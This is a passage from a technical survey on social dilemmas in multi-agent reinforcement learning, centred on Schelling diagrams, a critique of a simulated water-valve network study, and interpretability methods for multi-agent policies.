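Games with the same type of payoff table could still lead to different behaviour. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that defection is hard to learn in Gathering because it requires aiming a beam at a moving rival, while cooperation is hard to learn in Wolfpack because it requires hunting together. The four payoffs do not measure that difficulty.

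Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, moved to twelve agents and replaced the two-player table with Schelling diagrams. Their agents share a field where apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. Agents can fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The diagrams compare *taggers*, which use the beam, with non-taggers.

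After 500 training episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered everyone's returns. After 3,000 episodes, the same replacement still lowered the non-taggers' returns but raised those of the remaining taggers, if there were already more than five non-taggers. By then an agent got a higher return from tagging whatever the others did, so in equilibrium all twelve tagged. The average return would have been highest with seven non-taggers.

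The rules of the environment stayed the same, but the policies behind both labels had kept learning. A diagram for valves that learn while in service could become outdated in the same way.

Hughes and colleagues then wrote the general definition and applied it to two games with five agents, Harvest and Cleanup, both of which met the conditions. Harvest resembles the apple field in the study by Perolat and colleagues. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply, which earns them nothing directly.

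### Deciding which policies cooperate

Each of these diagrams required somebody to label the policies, and researchers have used several methods to do so.

Leibo and colleagues labelled policies by the conditions they were trained in. Policies counted as cooperating if they were trained where apples were plentiful or conflict had little effect, and as defecting if they were trained where apples were scarce and a beam hit removed the rival for a long time. This method is simple, but a policy may behave differently when moved to another environment. Agents trained under scarcity did fire the beam much more often, which is some evidence that the labels fitted.

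Their formal definition uses *measured behaviour* instead. The analyst picks a measure, such as how often an agent fires the beam, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between get no label. The result depends on the thresholds and on whether the measure captures cooperation. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in their harvesting games by the number of apples left on the map. Agents trained to be altruistic sometimes left apples for others, but nobody picked them, so the agents scored well on this measure while the group's return fell.

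Tagging is even harder to classify. It looks hostile, but in Perolat and colleagues' experiments it kept some agents out of the field and gave the apples time to grow back. When they disabled the tagging beam, agents used the apples much less sustainably. They called the two choices "left" and "right", and drew further diagrams for fast and slow agents and for large and small networks. Any division of policies into two sets produces a pair of curves, whether or not the division relates to cooperation. In the water study, Pretorius and colleagues sort policies by the valves' level of restraint.

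Guo and colleagues label policies by *reward scheme*. Agents trained on a reward shared by the whole group are cooperators, and agents trained on their own rewards are defectors. They ran 30 episodes for their diagrams and found a dilemma in all nine of their environments. Fear appeared in six of them, and mainly greed in the other three.

This method needs no measure of behaviour and works the same way in every environment. But the reward scheme determines what an agent is trained to do, which may differ from what it learns to do. An agent with a common reward counts as a cooperator even if it does nothing while others earn its reward. In Guo and colleagues' version of Clean Up, agents with a common reward did far worse than a group could. Their average return was about 970, compared with about 1,780 for agents that valued another's reward half as much as their own.

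Researchers can also force the behaviour they want. Hughes and colleagues stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of Harvest, and removed some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup. This leaves little doubt about what the restricted agents will do. But the question was what an agent gains by choosing differently, and this method compares agents with different abilities.

### How much sharing would solve the dilemma

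The definition in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) is stricter in one way, since every additional cooperator must raise the group's total payoff. The late game in the study by Perolat and colleagues would not meet this requirement, because the average return peaked at seven non-taggers rather than at none or twelve. The definition is looser in another way, since defecting has to benefit the individual in only one situation, which need not be at either end of the curves.

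Willis and colleagues also ask how strong a dilemma is. Suppose every agent keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that it receives

$$R_i'=sR_i+\frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

The *self-interest level* is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperating is still the better choice whatever the others do. The lower it is, the more agents must share.

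For the four valves, the tightest limit comes from the row with $k=2$. A valve that cooperates there earns 5, and the others earn 16 in total. If it defects, it earns 6 and the others earn 12. Cooperating is better if

$$5s+\frac{16(1-s)}{3}>6s+\frac{12(1-s)}{3}$$

which holds when $s$ is below $4/7$. The valves could therefore keep just under 57% of their own rewards. A designer could use such a calculation to decide how much of the neighbours' rewards to add to each valve's own.

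In a game with learned policies, the payoffs change as the agents adapt to the sharing, so Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training. They first train agents on their own rewards, then increase the sharing until the group's total reward is statistically as good as the best observed. With seven agents, the level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest, a game like Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Agents in either game would have to give away roughly 70% of their rewards.

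Group size also mattered in Commons Harvest. Groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, while groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. A water company that tests a reward scheme on four valves could miss a dilemma that appears with seven.

### An apparent dilemma that failed the test

Willis and colleagues expected a third game, Externality Mushrooms, to be a dilemma as well. Five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points shared among all five, and a blue one gives 3 points shared among the other four. An agent gets only 0.4 points from eating a green mushroom, so the game seems to reward selfishness.

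But the groups did slightly worse as agents shared more of their rewards. Willis and colleagues then drew a Schelling diagram from 225 episodes for each number of cooperators. The group did best with one defector, which violates their definition of a social dilemma, and agents were generally better off cooperating. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later, when the others eat the new green mushrooms.

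Agents that trained in the full group from the start still ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little. Each would have gained by switching to green, but the benefit came so much later that the training algorithm didn't connect it with the choice. Agents learned to eat green mushrooms when Willis and colleagues began with a single player and added the others gradually. The poor result came from a failure to learn, which better training could fix but sharing rewards could not. Engineers whose valves waste water would need to know whether they have a learning failure or a social dilemma.

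The test can thus refute a designer's belief that an environment is a dilemma, but only for the policies in the diagram. Guo and colleagues found fear in their own mushroom game and fear without greed in their harvesting games, whereas Willis and colleagues found that an agent always did better by defecting in Commons Harvest. The two groups used different versions of these games, so differences in what they called cooperation and defection may not explain all of the disagreement. But the meaning of "defector" does vary between papers. A defector in Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup can't clean at all, while the defectors that Willis and colleagues chose for Clean Up do clean, but tend to start later than the cooperators.

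### What two labels and interchangeable agents leave out

A diagram can show that nobody gains by switching from the chosen cooperating policy to the chosen defecting one, but some third policy might still do better. For example, a valve could hold back for most of the run and drain the plant just before the end, or cooperate only while its neighbours do. As with any empirical game, the regret an analyst reads from the diagram is only a lower bound on the true regret.

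The assumption that agents are interchangeable hides other problems. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays the other, who stays quiet, the betrayer gets five years and the victim three. Both face a prisoner's dilemma, but someone comparing only their sentences might take the betrayer for the victim. Demir and colleagues warn that training methods that reward agents for equal payoffs can fail in the same way and encourage a worse-off agent to defect.

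Averages can also hide an agent's incentive to defect. Suppose that when all four valves cooperate, three of them would each lose 2 by defecting and the fourth would gain 1. The average result of defecting would be a loss of 1.25, so the diagram would wrongly show full cooperation as an equilibrium.

Separate curves for each valve would show this, but they are not enough if it matters *which* of the others cooperate. Schelling mentions cases in which people are affected only by those upstream. For a valve at the end of a pipe, two cooperators upstream could help far more than two elsewhere. With four valves, the analysis would have to consider eight combinations of the others' choices for each valve, instead of four values of $k$. With twelve valves, it would have to consider 2,048 combinations for each, instead of twelve values.

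## The water network study

In 2020 Pretorius and colleagues applied Schelling diagrams to their simulated water network, using two labels and treating the agents as interchangeable. They wanted to know how the equilibria change when the valves share different kinds of information. Most of the systems they trained had an inefficient or unequal equilibrium, but only the one that used NeurComm met their test for a social dilemma. The network is simple enough to check many of these findings by arithmetic, and doing so changes how some of them should be interpreted.

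### The plant and its valves

The treatment plant starts with 0.5 units of water and gains a constant amount $c$ at every step. Each open valve pipes 0.025 units per step to its sector, so four open valves draw 0.1. A training run ends after 1,000 steps or as soon as the plant runs dry.

Pretorius and colleagues measure *restraint*, the share of time that a valve spends shut. If the four valves have an average restraint of $\rho$ and spread their use evenly, the water level $w$ changes at each step by

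$$w_{t+1}-w_t=c-0.1(1-\rho)$$

The level therefore holds steady when $\rho=1-10c$, assuming that the plant never overflows.

The refill does not depend on how much water is left, whereas in Perolat and colleagues' apple field a bare patch never grows back. Overuse does harm in the water network only because the run ends when the plant is empty. If the run continued, four valves that never closed would keep sharing the whole inflow, and no water would be lost. A real plant can refill after running dry, so the conflict between these valves depends heavily on the rule that ends the run.

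Each valve's reward is the water it delivers plus a fraction $\alpha$ of what its neighbours deliver. The main experiments use $\alpha=0.1$, which weights a valve's own sector more heavily than its neighbours'. The supplement reports results for $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$.

### Seven ways of sharing information

All seven algorithms train two networks per valve. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates future reward. Training shifts the actor towards actions that lead to more reward than the critic estimated. The algorithms differ in what the valves share.

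| Algorithm | What the valves share |
|---|---|
| IA2C | Nothing |
| NA2C | Neighbours' observations and actions |
| FPrint | The same, plus neighbours' current policies |
| ConseNet | As in NA2C, but training also averages each critic with the neighbours' critics |
| DIAL | Learned messages, which the receiver encodes and adds together |
| CommNet | Learned messages, which the receiver averages before encoding |
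| NeurComm | Learned messages, which the receiver keeps separate, plus neighbours' observations and policies |

The first four send no messages. The last three send *differentiable* messages, meaning that when training corrects a receiver's network, the correction also passes back to the sender's.

### Training under plenty and scarcity

In the first stage, Pretorius and colleagues trained valves at seven refill rates. At the highest rate, 0.1, the plant can supply four open valves indefinitely. For each rate, the table gives the restraint that would hold the water level steady and the label that a policy with exactly that restraint would receive in the second stage.

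| Refill rate $c$ | Restraint that holds the level steady | Label in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | Defecting |
| 0.088 | 12% | Defecting |
| 0.077 | 23% | Defecting |
| 0.065 | 35% | None |
| 0.053 | 47% | Cooperating |
| 0.042 | 58% | Cooperating |
| 0.03 | 70% | Cooperating |

As expected, the trained valves showed less restraint when the plant refilled quickly. When it refilled slowly, restraint varied with the algorithm, and valves that used learned messages tended to show less of it than the others. Pretorius and colleagues suggest that these valves may coordinate better and so can draw closer to the plant's limit without emptying it.

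That explanation can hold only if average restraint stays above a minimum. Over 1,000 steps, the valves can use no more than the initial 0.5 units plus the inflow, however they time their openings. At $c=0.03$, a run therefore needs an average restraint of at least 69.5% to reach the end. Communication could help overcautious valves reduce their restraint to that level, but any group that averages less runs the plant dry.

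Three algorithms, IA2C, NA2C and FPrint, showed markedly less restraint at 0.03 than at 0.042, although more was needed at 0.03. Pretorius and colleagues call this short-sighted behaviour and an instance of the *tragedy of the commons*, in which users exhaust a resource they would all have been better off preserving. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, suggested that cooperation was no longer worthwhile in such scarcity, and Pretorius and colleagues accepted this reading in their reply.

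Cooperation would have greatly increased the group's total deliveries. At $c=0.03$, four valves that never close empty the plant in about 7 steps and deliver 0.18 units each. Four valves that stay shut 70% of the time would keep the plant from emptying for all 1,000 steps and deliver 7.5 units each. Chu and colleagues discounted later deliveries by 1% per step, which reduces these amounts to 0.17 and 0.75, still more than a fourfold difference.

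A valve gains nothing by holding back if the other three never close. It can extend the run from 7 steps to 11 at most, and only by delivering nothing itself. The more it opens, the more it delivers. The three failing systems may have been stuck in this situation, or training may have failed to find a reward hundreds of steps away, as happened to the mushroom eaters in Willis and colleagues' study. The restraint figures fit both explanations. One way to separate them would be to start training with valves that already stay shut 70% of the time and see whether that restraint lasts.

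### Two labels and a new refill rate

In the second stage, Pretorius and colleagues labelled policies with less than 25% restraint as defecting and those with more than 35% as cooperating. They then ran mixed groups of four for up to 100 steps in a plant with a refill rate of 0.055, and used the average payoffs to draw one Schelling diagram per algorithm.

The tests used an inflow of 0.055 per step. No policy had trained at that rate, although some had trained at 0.053. Each test run lasted 100 steps, a tenth as long as a training run. At this inflow, the water level holds steady if the valves show 45% restraint. Restraint of 40% is enough to last the whole test, because the valves can also use up the initial 0.5 units. A group of four valves at the 35% threshold counts as fully cooperative, but it draws 0.065 per step and so empties the plant in 50 steps, halfway through the test.

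The defecting label is also imprecise. A policy that matched a refill rate of 0.077 perfectly would stay shut 23% of the time and count as defecting, although it never took more than its own plant could supply. It would drain a plant that refills more slowly, as Pretorius and colleagues intended, but it would do so because its behaviour suits a faster refill rate, not because it had learned to exploit cooperative neighbours.

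Valves also receive the water level as an input. A valve that rarely closed in a full plant may close more often in a draining one, so a label based on its training may not describe its behaviour in the test. Measuring each valve's restraint in the mixed runs could settle this.

### The equilibria

Under IA2C, where the valves share nothing, the diagram has two equilibria. Either two valves cooperate and two defect, or all four cooperate, which gives the highest average payoff. Pretorius and colleagues consider both unstable, because a disturbance could leave the group with three cooperators and one defector, where any valve would gain by switching. The group then reaches full cooperation if the defector switches first, or an even split if a cooperator does.

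For most of the other algorithms, a valve does better by cooperating unless all the others cooperate, in which case it does better by defecting. In the terms of the previous section, there is greed but no fear. Pretorius and colleagues merged these two conditions because they found the words too human for an engineered system, so their test doesn't distinguish greed from fear.

Under DIAL and CommNet, the equilibrium has the highest average payoff of any mix of cooperators and defectors. Pretorius and colleagues still class it as inefficient because they assume that all sectors matter equally, and the cooperators' sectors receive less water than the defectors'.

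Valves that don't learn can produce the same pattern. Suppose each valve opens at random, regardless of the water level. Cooperating valves open 53% of the time, which suits a refill rate of 0.053, and defecting valves open 77% of the time, which suits 0.077. Each valve also gets credit for a tenth of what every other valve delivers. At a refill rate of 0.055 over 100 steps, ignoring random variation, the payoffs are as follows.

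| Other valves that cooperate | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 2.32 |

The only pure equilibrium has three cooperators and one defector. Together they deliver 5.9 of the 6.0 units of water available, while four cooperators would deliver 5.3 and leave 0.7 in the plant. The defector mostly takes water that would otherwise go unused, but its sector receives 45% more than each of the others. As under DIAL and CommNet, the equilibrium is best for the group but unequal.

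Much of the shape of those diagrams may therefore come from the water balance and the choice of labels, rather than from anything specific to learned behaviour. The differences between algorithms still need another explanation, because all seven were run on the same plant.

### Why NeurComm stood out

At $\alpha=0.1$, NeurComm was the only algorithm under which cooperating gave a valve a higher payoff, whatever the others did. Full cooperation was therefore the equilibrium, and it also gave the highest average payoff.

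After several reviewers asked why, Pretorius and colleagues added three measures from Perolat and colleagues: the group's total reward, how equally the agents share it, and how well they sustain the resource. When all four valves cooperated, NeurComm achieved a higher total reward and better sustainability than the other algorithms with learned messages, but a less equal distribution. Pretorius and colleagues take this as some evidence that NeurComm coordinates the valves better. One reviewer replied that the additions were more descriptive than causal, which seems right. The less equal distribution is also awkward, because inequality was the reason for faulting DIAL and CommNet.

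Another reviewer noticed that cooperating and defecting valves earned about the same under NeurComm, unlike under the other algorithms. Communication could have removed the dilemma, if messages from neighbours that hold back lead a valve used to plentiful water to hold back too. But the earnings would also be similar if the two sets of NeurComm policies behaved almost identically in the test. The diagram would then not be comparing cooperation with defection, and the absence of a dilemma would be little evidence about the effect of communication.

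*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, the paper that introduced NeurComm, suggests a possible mechanism. Chu and colleagues separately tested NeurComm's two main features: keeping incoming messages apart instead of summing them, and including the neighbours' policies. Each feature improved learning in some traffic or driving tasks, and the benefits were cumulative. Nobody has reported the same test for the valves.

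NeurComm was not the best choice everywhere even in that work. The table gives average scores, and higher ones (closer to zero) are better.

| Task | NeurComm | FPrint |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals, artificial grid | −136.1 | −155.9 |
| Traffic signals, Monaco | −226.3 | −359.4 |
| Platoon, catching up | −94.6 | −57.8 |
| Platoon, slowing down | −934.7 | −697.9 |

Chu and colleagues suggest that the delay in passing on information makes that information less useful in simple tasks that need quick reactions. The water result does not show that NeurComm removes dilemmas in general.

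### Changing the weight on neighbours' rewards

The supplementary results make NeurComm's success look more fragile. When valves are rewarded only for their own deliveries ($\alpha=0$), most of the algorithms without learned messages show very little restraint at any refill rate. For IA2C, NA2C and FPrint, Pretorius and colleagues could not assemble any group in which all four valves counted as cooperating. The diagrams for these three algorithms therefore lack the payoff of full cooperation, which is needed to check two of the three conditions for a dilemma.

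Most of the equilibria at $\alpha=0$ are inefficient. Only DIAL and CommNet have an equilibrium in which all the valves cooperate and the payoff is best for both the individual and the group. NeurComm has no such equilibrium, so its advantage in the main experiment depended on giving each valve a small share of its neighbours' rewards.

If the randomly opening valves got no credit for each other's deliveries, a valve facing three defectors would earn 0.41 by cooperating and 0.44 by defecting, so full defection would be a second equilibrium. Credit for a tenth of the others' deliveries is just enough to make cooperating the better choice.

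At $\alpha=1$, connected valves pursue a common reward. At this weight, IA2C, NA2C and FPrint earned the most with a mixture of cooperators and defectors, while ConseNet, DIAL, CommNet and NeurComm earned the most when everyone cooperated. ConseNet resembled the communicating algorithms at all three weights, although its valves exchange no messages. Pretorius and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of critics during training. If they are right, a shared estimate of future reward can partly replace communication, and dividing the seven systems only by whether they communicate is too simple.

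Using a single weight for all the algorithms may also have affected their ranking. Chu and colleagues tuned a similar weight for each algorithm and task, and the best values ranged from 0.8 to 1. Their weight also covers more distant agents, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but it's quite possible that some of the valve systems would have done better at a weight between 0.1 and 1.

### How reliable the payoffs are

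Pretorius and colleagues refined their payoff estimates with the bootstrap, which can't supply variation that the original runs missed. They acknowledge that some of the original samples had almost no variety, sometimes an effective sample size of one. Under IA2C, for example, a lone cooperator's payoff was the same in every resample. This payoff is part of the second condition for a dilemma and determines whether full defection is an equilibrium.

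For the NeurComm equilibrium, the original average payoff was 1.5375 and the bootstrap average was 1.5361. This agreement suggests that the calculation was done correctly, but not that the original average is accurate, because resampled averages centre on the original average either way.

The plant can supply 6.0 units in 100 steps, or 1.5 per valve, so the figure of 1.5375 probably includes the credit for neighbours' deliveries. If each valve has two or three neighbours, the valves delivered roughly 1.2 to 1.3 units each, or about 80% to 85% of what was available. The best system in the study would then have been optimal only among the mixtures tested, and a better policy could have delivered noticeably more.

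The study also used only four valves, so a diagram has only a few possible positions for an equilibrium. A reviewer pointed out that if DIAL's curves kept their shape as the number of valves grew, the equilibrium would move towards fewer cooperators, but the best point for the group would stay where it was. The match between the equilibrium and the group's best point may therefore be an accident of having four valves. The reviewer conceded that the curves would probably change shape in a larger group, and noted that the argument does not affect NeurComm.

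According to the meta-review of Pretorius and colleagues' paper, one weakness is that it studies one small problem but is presented as more general. The reviewers disagreed about whether the problem was too small to be meaningful. The experiment supports the claim that the equilibria depend on the information structure, at least in this network with these labels, but it is much weaker evidence about which structure a water company should choose.

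### A failure without an alarm

The meta-reviewer also asked Pretorius and colleagues to consider what would happen if a deployed system failed. They warn in their published broader impact statement that nothing signals when a system has reached a poor equilibrium.

When the valves open randomly, the plant delivers 98% of the available water at equilibrium and never runs dry during the test. An operator who watches total deliveries would be satisfied, and would have to compare the four meters to discover that one sector is favoured. If all four valves cooperated, the meters would show the same reading and the water level would rise, but 12% of the available water would go undelivered. To notice this shortfall, the operator would have to know how much the plant could have supplied. Calculating that takes one line of arithmetic here, but would require a separate model in a real network with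 leaks, storage limits and uncertain rain.

### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the experiment, although its code is public. Pretorius and colleagues promised follow-up work on the website of InstaDeep, the company behind the study. They said they would study larger systems and more environments, and investigate why particular equilibria arise. That work does not seem to have appeared either.

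The closest later parallel is *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models instead of valves with trained policies. The researchers gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve and told each to maintain its own electricity supply. The copies could not communicate, but they could store energy, contribute to the reserve or reduce their own demand. As in the water study, the researchers varied how quickly the resource regenerated. Unlike the water plant, the reserve regenerates more slowly once it falls below a certain level.

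Groups from three model families preserved the reserve when demand was within the fastest possible regrowth, and all overdrew it when demand was higher. When demand was 20% above that limit, the average reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest within five to seven rounds. This resembles the loss of restraint at the scarcest refill rate, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues could say more about the cause because they calculated what optimal users would do under the same conditions. Even purely self-interested users would sustain the reserve if they gave enough weight to later service, so depletion was avoidable without changing the incentives. Pretorius and colleagues had no such benchmark, so their results leave open whether the valves were trapped by their incentives or had merely learned badly.

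Other work changes how a group divides the resource rather than what its members share. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulated agents that contribute to overlapping local pools and tend to copy successful neighbours. Dividing each pool equally made cooperation collapse, because agents received a share whether or not they contributed. Dividing it in proportion to contributions kept cooperation at about one half and produced high inequality. A trained planner that set the shares raised cooperation to nearly 100% with much less inequality. The agents followed a fixed copying rule, so the study doesn't show whether learning valves would respond the same way.

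Research on water control has moved to larger systems. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence* (2025) still described water applications of MARL as limited to small systems that scaled poorly. In *MARLIN*, Fu, Lin and Xiong (2025) train controllers for networks of reservoirs and test them on US Geological Survey data. A language model uses weather forecasts and regulations to adjust how strongly neighbouring reservoirs coordinate. They report a 68% faster response to floods and 35% less computation.

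These are measures of performance, and a system could do well on them while settling into an unequal equilibrium. Applying the two-stage method to the water network would take more than extra computing time, because Fu and colleagues' agents are not interchangeable. Water released by one reservoir flows to those below it, with losses along the way, so a single Schelling diagram would not describe the agents.

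## Looking inside the policies

A payoff table can show that two valves do better together than with other partners, but not how they do so. Suppose an engineer trains four valves for a plant like the one in the water study. Over 100 steps, valves 1 and 2 deliver 1.75 units each, and valves 3 and 4 deliver 1.25 each. The total is 6.0 units, the most the plant can supply. The engineer doesn't know that valves 1 and 2 have learned a signal. Whenever valve 1 shuts, valve 2 opens on the next step, before the water level has risen far enough for valves 3 and 4 to open.

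The engineer uses EGTA, replacing the policy of valve 1, valve 2 or both with policies from another training run. The deliveries in the table are invented, with valve 1's listed first.

| | Valve 2 keeps its policy | Valve 2 gets a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Valve 1 keeps its policy** | 1.75, 1.75 | 1.4, 1.5 |
| **Valve 1 gets a replacement** | 1.5, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The original pair is an equilibrium, because either valve's delivery would drop from 1.75 to 1.5 if it switched alone. The two replacements are also an equilibrium. Suppose that all four valves deliver 1.5 when the replacements are used. The engineer now knows that the original policies depend on each other and reduce delivery to the other two sectors by 0.25 units each. But the table doesn't show whether a valve shuts or what another valve does one step later.

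### Searching a trained network

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue for examining networks after training. The alternative, designing networks that people can read from the start, often reduces performance and is hard to scale to many agents. They survey techniques from research on image and language models and suggest uses for them in MARL, but report no experiments. Three of these techniques could help with the valves.

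A *probe* tests whether a network's internal values contain a given piece of information. The engineer records the 64 values $h$ in valve 2's memory layer at every step, and notes whether valve 1 has just shut. A simple formula then estimates the probability that it has:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

The engineer fits $w$ and $b$ on some runs and checks the estimates on others. Valve 1 is open 70% of the time, so a useful probe has to beat the 70% accuracy of always guessing "open". Even an accurate probe doesn't show that valve 2 uses the information, because a network can carry information that never affects its actions.

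*Activation patching* tests for that effect. The engineer picks one moment when valve 1 has just shut and another when it hasn't, copies some of valve 2's internal values from the first moment into the second, and checks whether valve 2 now opens. If it does, those values probably carry the signal. However, patching can create a combination of values that never occurs in normal operation, and the network's response may then be misleading.

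Both techniques require the engineer to suspect a signal already. A *sparse autoencoder* can suggest what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the internal values from a few patterns $d_k$ out of a large set:

$$h\approx\sum_k f_k d_k,\qquad\text{with most } f_k=0$$

The engineer names each pattern by looking at the moments when it is active. This step is the weak point, because "Valve 1 has shut" and "the water level is about to rise" would fit almost the same moments, but only one would lead the engineer to the signal. Poupart and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can produce illusions and measures with little predictive power. They want researchers to test explanations outside the conditions in which the agents trained.

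### Signals without messages, and concepts people can read

Valve 1 sends its signal by shutting, so an engineer who reads only the messages between valves would miss it. A doctoral thesis offers a way to measure such signals. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained pursuers to catch a faster evader. They had no message channel but could see each other's positions. Grupen measured how much one agent's action reveals about another's action a step later:

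$$I(a_i^t;a_j^{t+1})=\sum_{a_i,a_j}P(a_i,a_j)\log_2\frac{P(a_i,a_j)}{P(a_i)P(a_j)}$$

The result is zero if the two actions are unrelated. Grupen's pursuers averaged 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for competing strategies. They could still catch an evader when moving at half its speed, whereas the competing strategies failed when the pursuers moved at less than 80% of its speed.

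Valves 1 and 2 are each open 70% of the time, and valve 2 always opens after valve 1 shuts. The measure for this pair is about 0.19 bits. Their actions could be related only because all the valves observe the same water level, so this doesn't prove there is a signal. The engineer can check by making valve 1 shut at random moments and seeing whether valve 2 still opens one step later.

Grupen also trained agents with a *concept bottleneck*. The network first estimates facts that people can understand, such as which way a teammate is facing, and then chooses its action from those estimates. An analyst can overwrite one estimate and measure how much the reward falls. In cooperative games, this test distinguished teams that coordinated from teams whose members acted independently, and the coordinating agents relied heavily on which way their teammate was facing. The test also revealed lazy agents.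 In a game of capture the flag, one agent did worse only when Grupen overwrote its estimates about the opposing attacker and its own flag, which identified it as the defender.

This approach depends on the designer thinking of the right concepts. If valve 2's list has no entry for valve 1's last action, the analyst has no estimate of it to overwrite. The network may still pass that information through another estimate, a problem known as concept leakage.

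In *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the network learns its own concepts. Each agent converts its history into a fixed number of concepts $c_k$, and a further network combines all the agents' concepts into a summary of the situation. Training pushes this summary to contain enough information to reconstruct the whole state of the game. The estimated value of an action is then

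$$Q=w\Big(\sum_k(\alpha_k+\beta_k)\,c_k\Big)+b$$

where $\alpha_k$ reflects how relevant a concept is to the overall situation, and $\beta_k$ how relevant it is in combination with the other agents' concepts. People name the concepts afterwards, by checking which parts of an agent's observation each one helps to reconstruct.

Sun and colleagues tested the method mainly on battles from the computer game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit. On a difficult map with eight units against nine, agents with 8 concepts did much worse than agents with 24. But with 24 concepts each, any two agents have 576 pairs of concepts between them, which is a lot for a person to read.

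They also interpret one battle. At first, agent 1's network gives its two teammates almost equal weight, 0.502 and 0.498. Later, agent 3 chases an enemy while agent 1 supports it from a distance, and the weight on agent 3 rises to 0.541. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights depend on who is fighting the main target, not who is closest. But the shift is small and comes from a single battle. A larger weight also doesn't show that agent 1 would have acted differently without agent 3. Overwriting the relevant concept, as Grupen did, would be a better test of whether it affects agent 1's actions.

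### Who deserves the credit

Another way to explain a group is to estimate how much each agent, or each set of agents, contributed to the result. Many training methods estimate a value $Q_i$ for each agent's action and combine these into a value for the team. Adding the values is easy to understand but leaves out any benefit from working together. Combining them with a general neural network can include such benefits, but people can't identify them by looking at the network. Listing every possible coalition would be clear but impractical, since 5 agents can form 31 coalitions and 20 agents can form more than a million.

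Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, use continued fractions instead. Their method, QCoFr, adds up several fractions of the form

$$\cfrac{1}{w_1Q+\cfrac{1}{w_2Q+\cdots}}$$

where $Q$ is the list of individual values and each $w$ is a list of learned weights. Expanding the fraction produces terms such as $Q_3Q_4$, and the coefficient of that term serves as the credit for agents 3 and 4 as a pair. A fraction with $d$ levels covers coalitions of up to $d$ agents, and the cost grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

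In a battle of five marines against six, a two-level version gave the highest credits to two pairs that were concentrating fire on the same enemy: 3.884 for agents 3 and 4, and 3.339 for agents 3 and 5. Agent 1, which had retreated with low health, got 0.552. In a four-level version, the largest credit went to agents 1, 3 and 4 together. That was a different trained team at a different moment, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the explanation can depend on the number of levels. On one map, performance peaked at six levels and then declined, and Xu and colleagues suspect that deeper versions fit accidental patterns. The credits describe the network's estimate of the team's value and don't measure what would have happened if agent 1 had stayed in the fight.

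QCoFr would probably assign a large credit to valves 1 and 2 as a pair, but the engineer would first have to retrain the valves with this method and a shared reward. The retrained valves might never develop the signal. Grupen's concept bottleneck and the learned concepts of Sun and colleagues have the same problem, which is a good reason to prefer methods that work on existing networks, as Poupart and colleagues do.

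In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) assign credit to agents using only their trained policies, without rewards. They process the agents' actions one at a time in different orders and measure how each action changes the other agents' choices. An agent gets credit if its action makes its teammates more certain about what to do, or brings their preferences closer together. In their example, one player steps on a key that opens a lock, and the other becomes more likely to take the newly opened path. Averaging an agent's credit over all the orders gives a version of the *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a joint payoff fairly.

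When valve 1 shuts, valve 2's probability of opening rises to 100%, so valve 1 would get credit for making valve 2's action more certain. But certainty isn't always good for the group, because a valve that is certain to open when the plant is nearly empty can end the run for all the agents. The amount of computation also grows quickly, roughly as $n2^n$ for $n$ agents, which is 64 for four valves and about 21 million for twenty.

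### Tracing a failure to its source

After a breakdown, an operator may care more about where the trouble began than about credit. The first agent to behave strangely is not always the source, because a small error by one agent can have a larger effect on another. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, therefore search for the source in two stages.

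The first stage slightly changes each agent's observation $o$ by an amount $\eta$. It uses a cost $J$, which is low when the network strongly favours its current action, and compares the actual change in $J$ with the change a straight line would predict:

$$L=J(o+\eta)-\big[J(o)+\nabla J(o)^\top\eta\big]$$

A large gap means that the agent's choice has become unusually sensitive to small changes. The method learns each agent's normal range from runs without faults and flags the first agent to leave its range. The second stage works backwards from that agent, using the critics, the networks that estimate future reward, to find whose actions were affecting it and whether that effect was growing. It then moves to the agent with the strongest such influence and repeats the search until it finds no stronger source.

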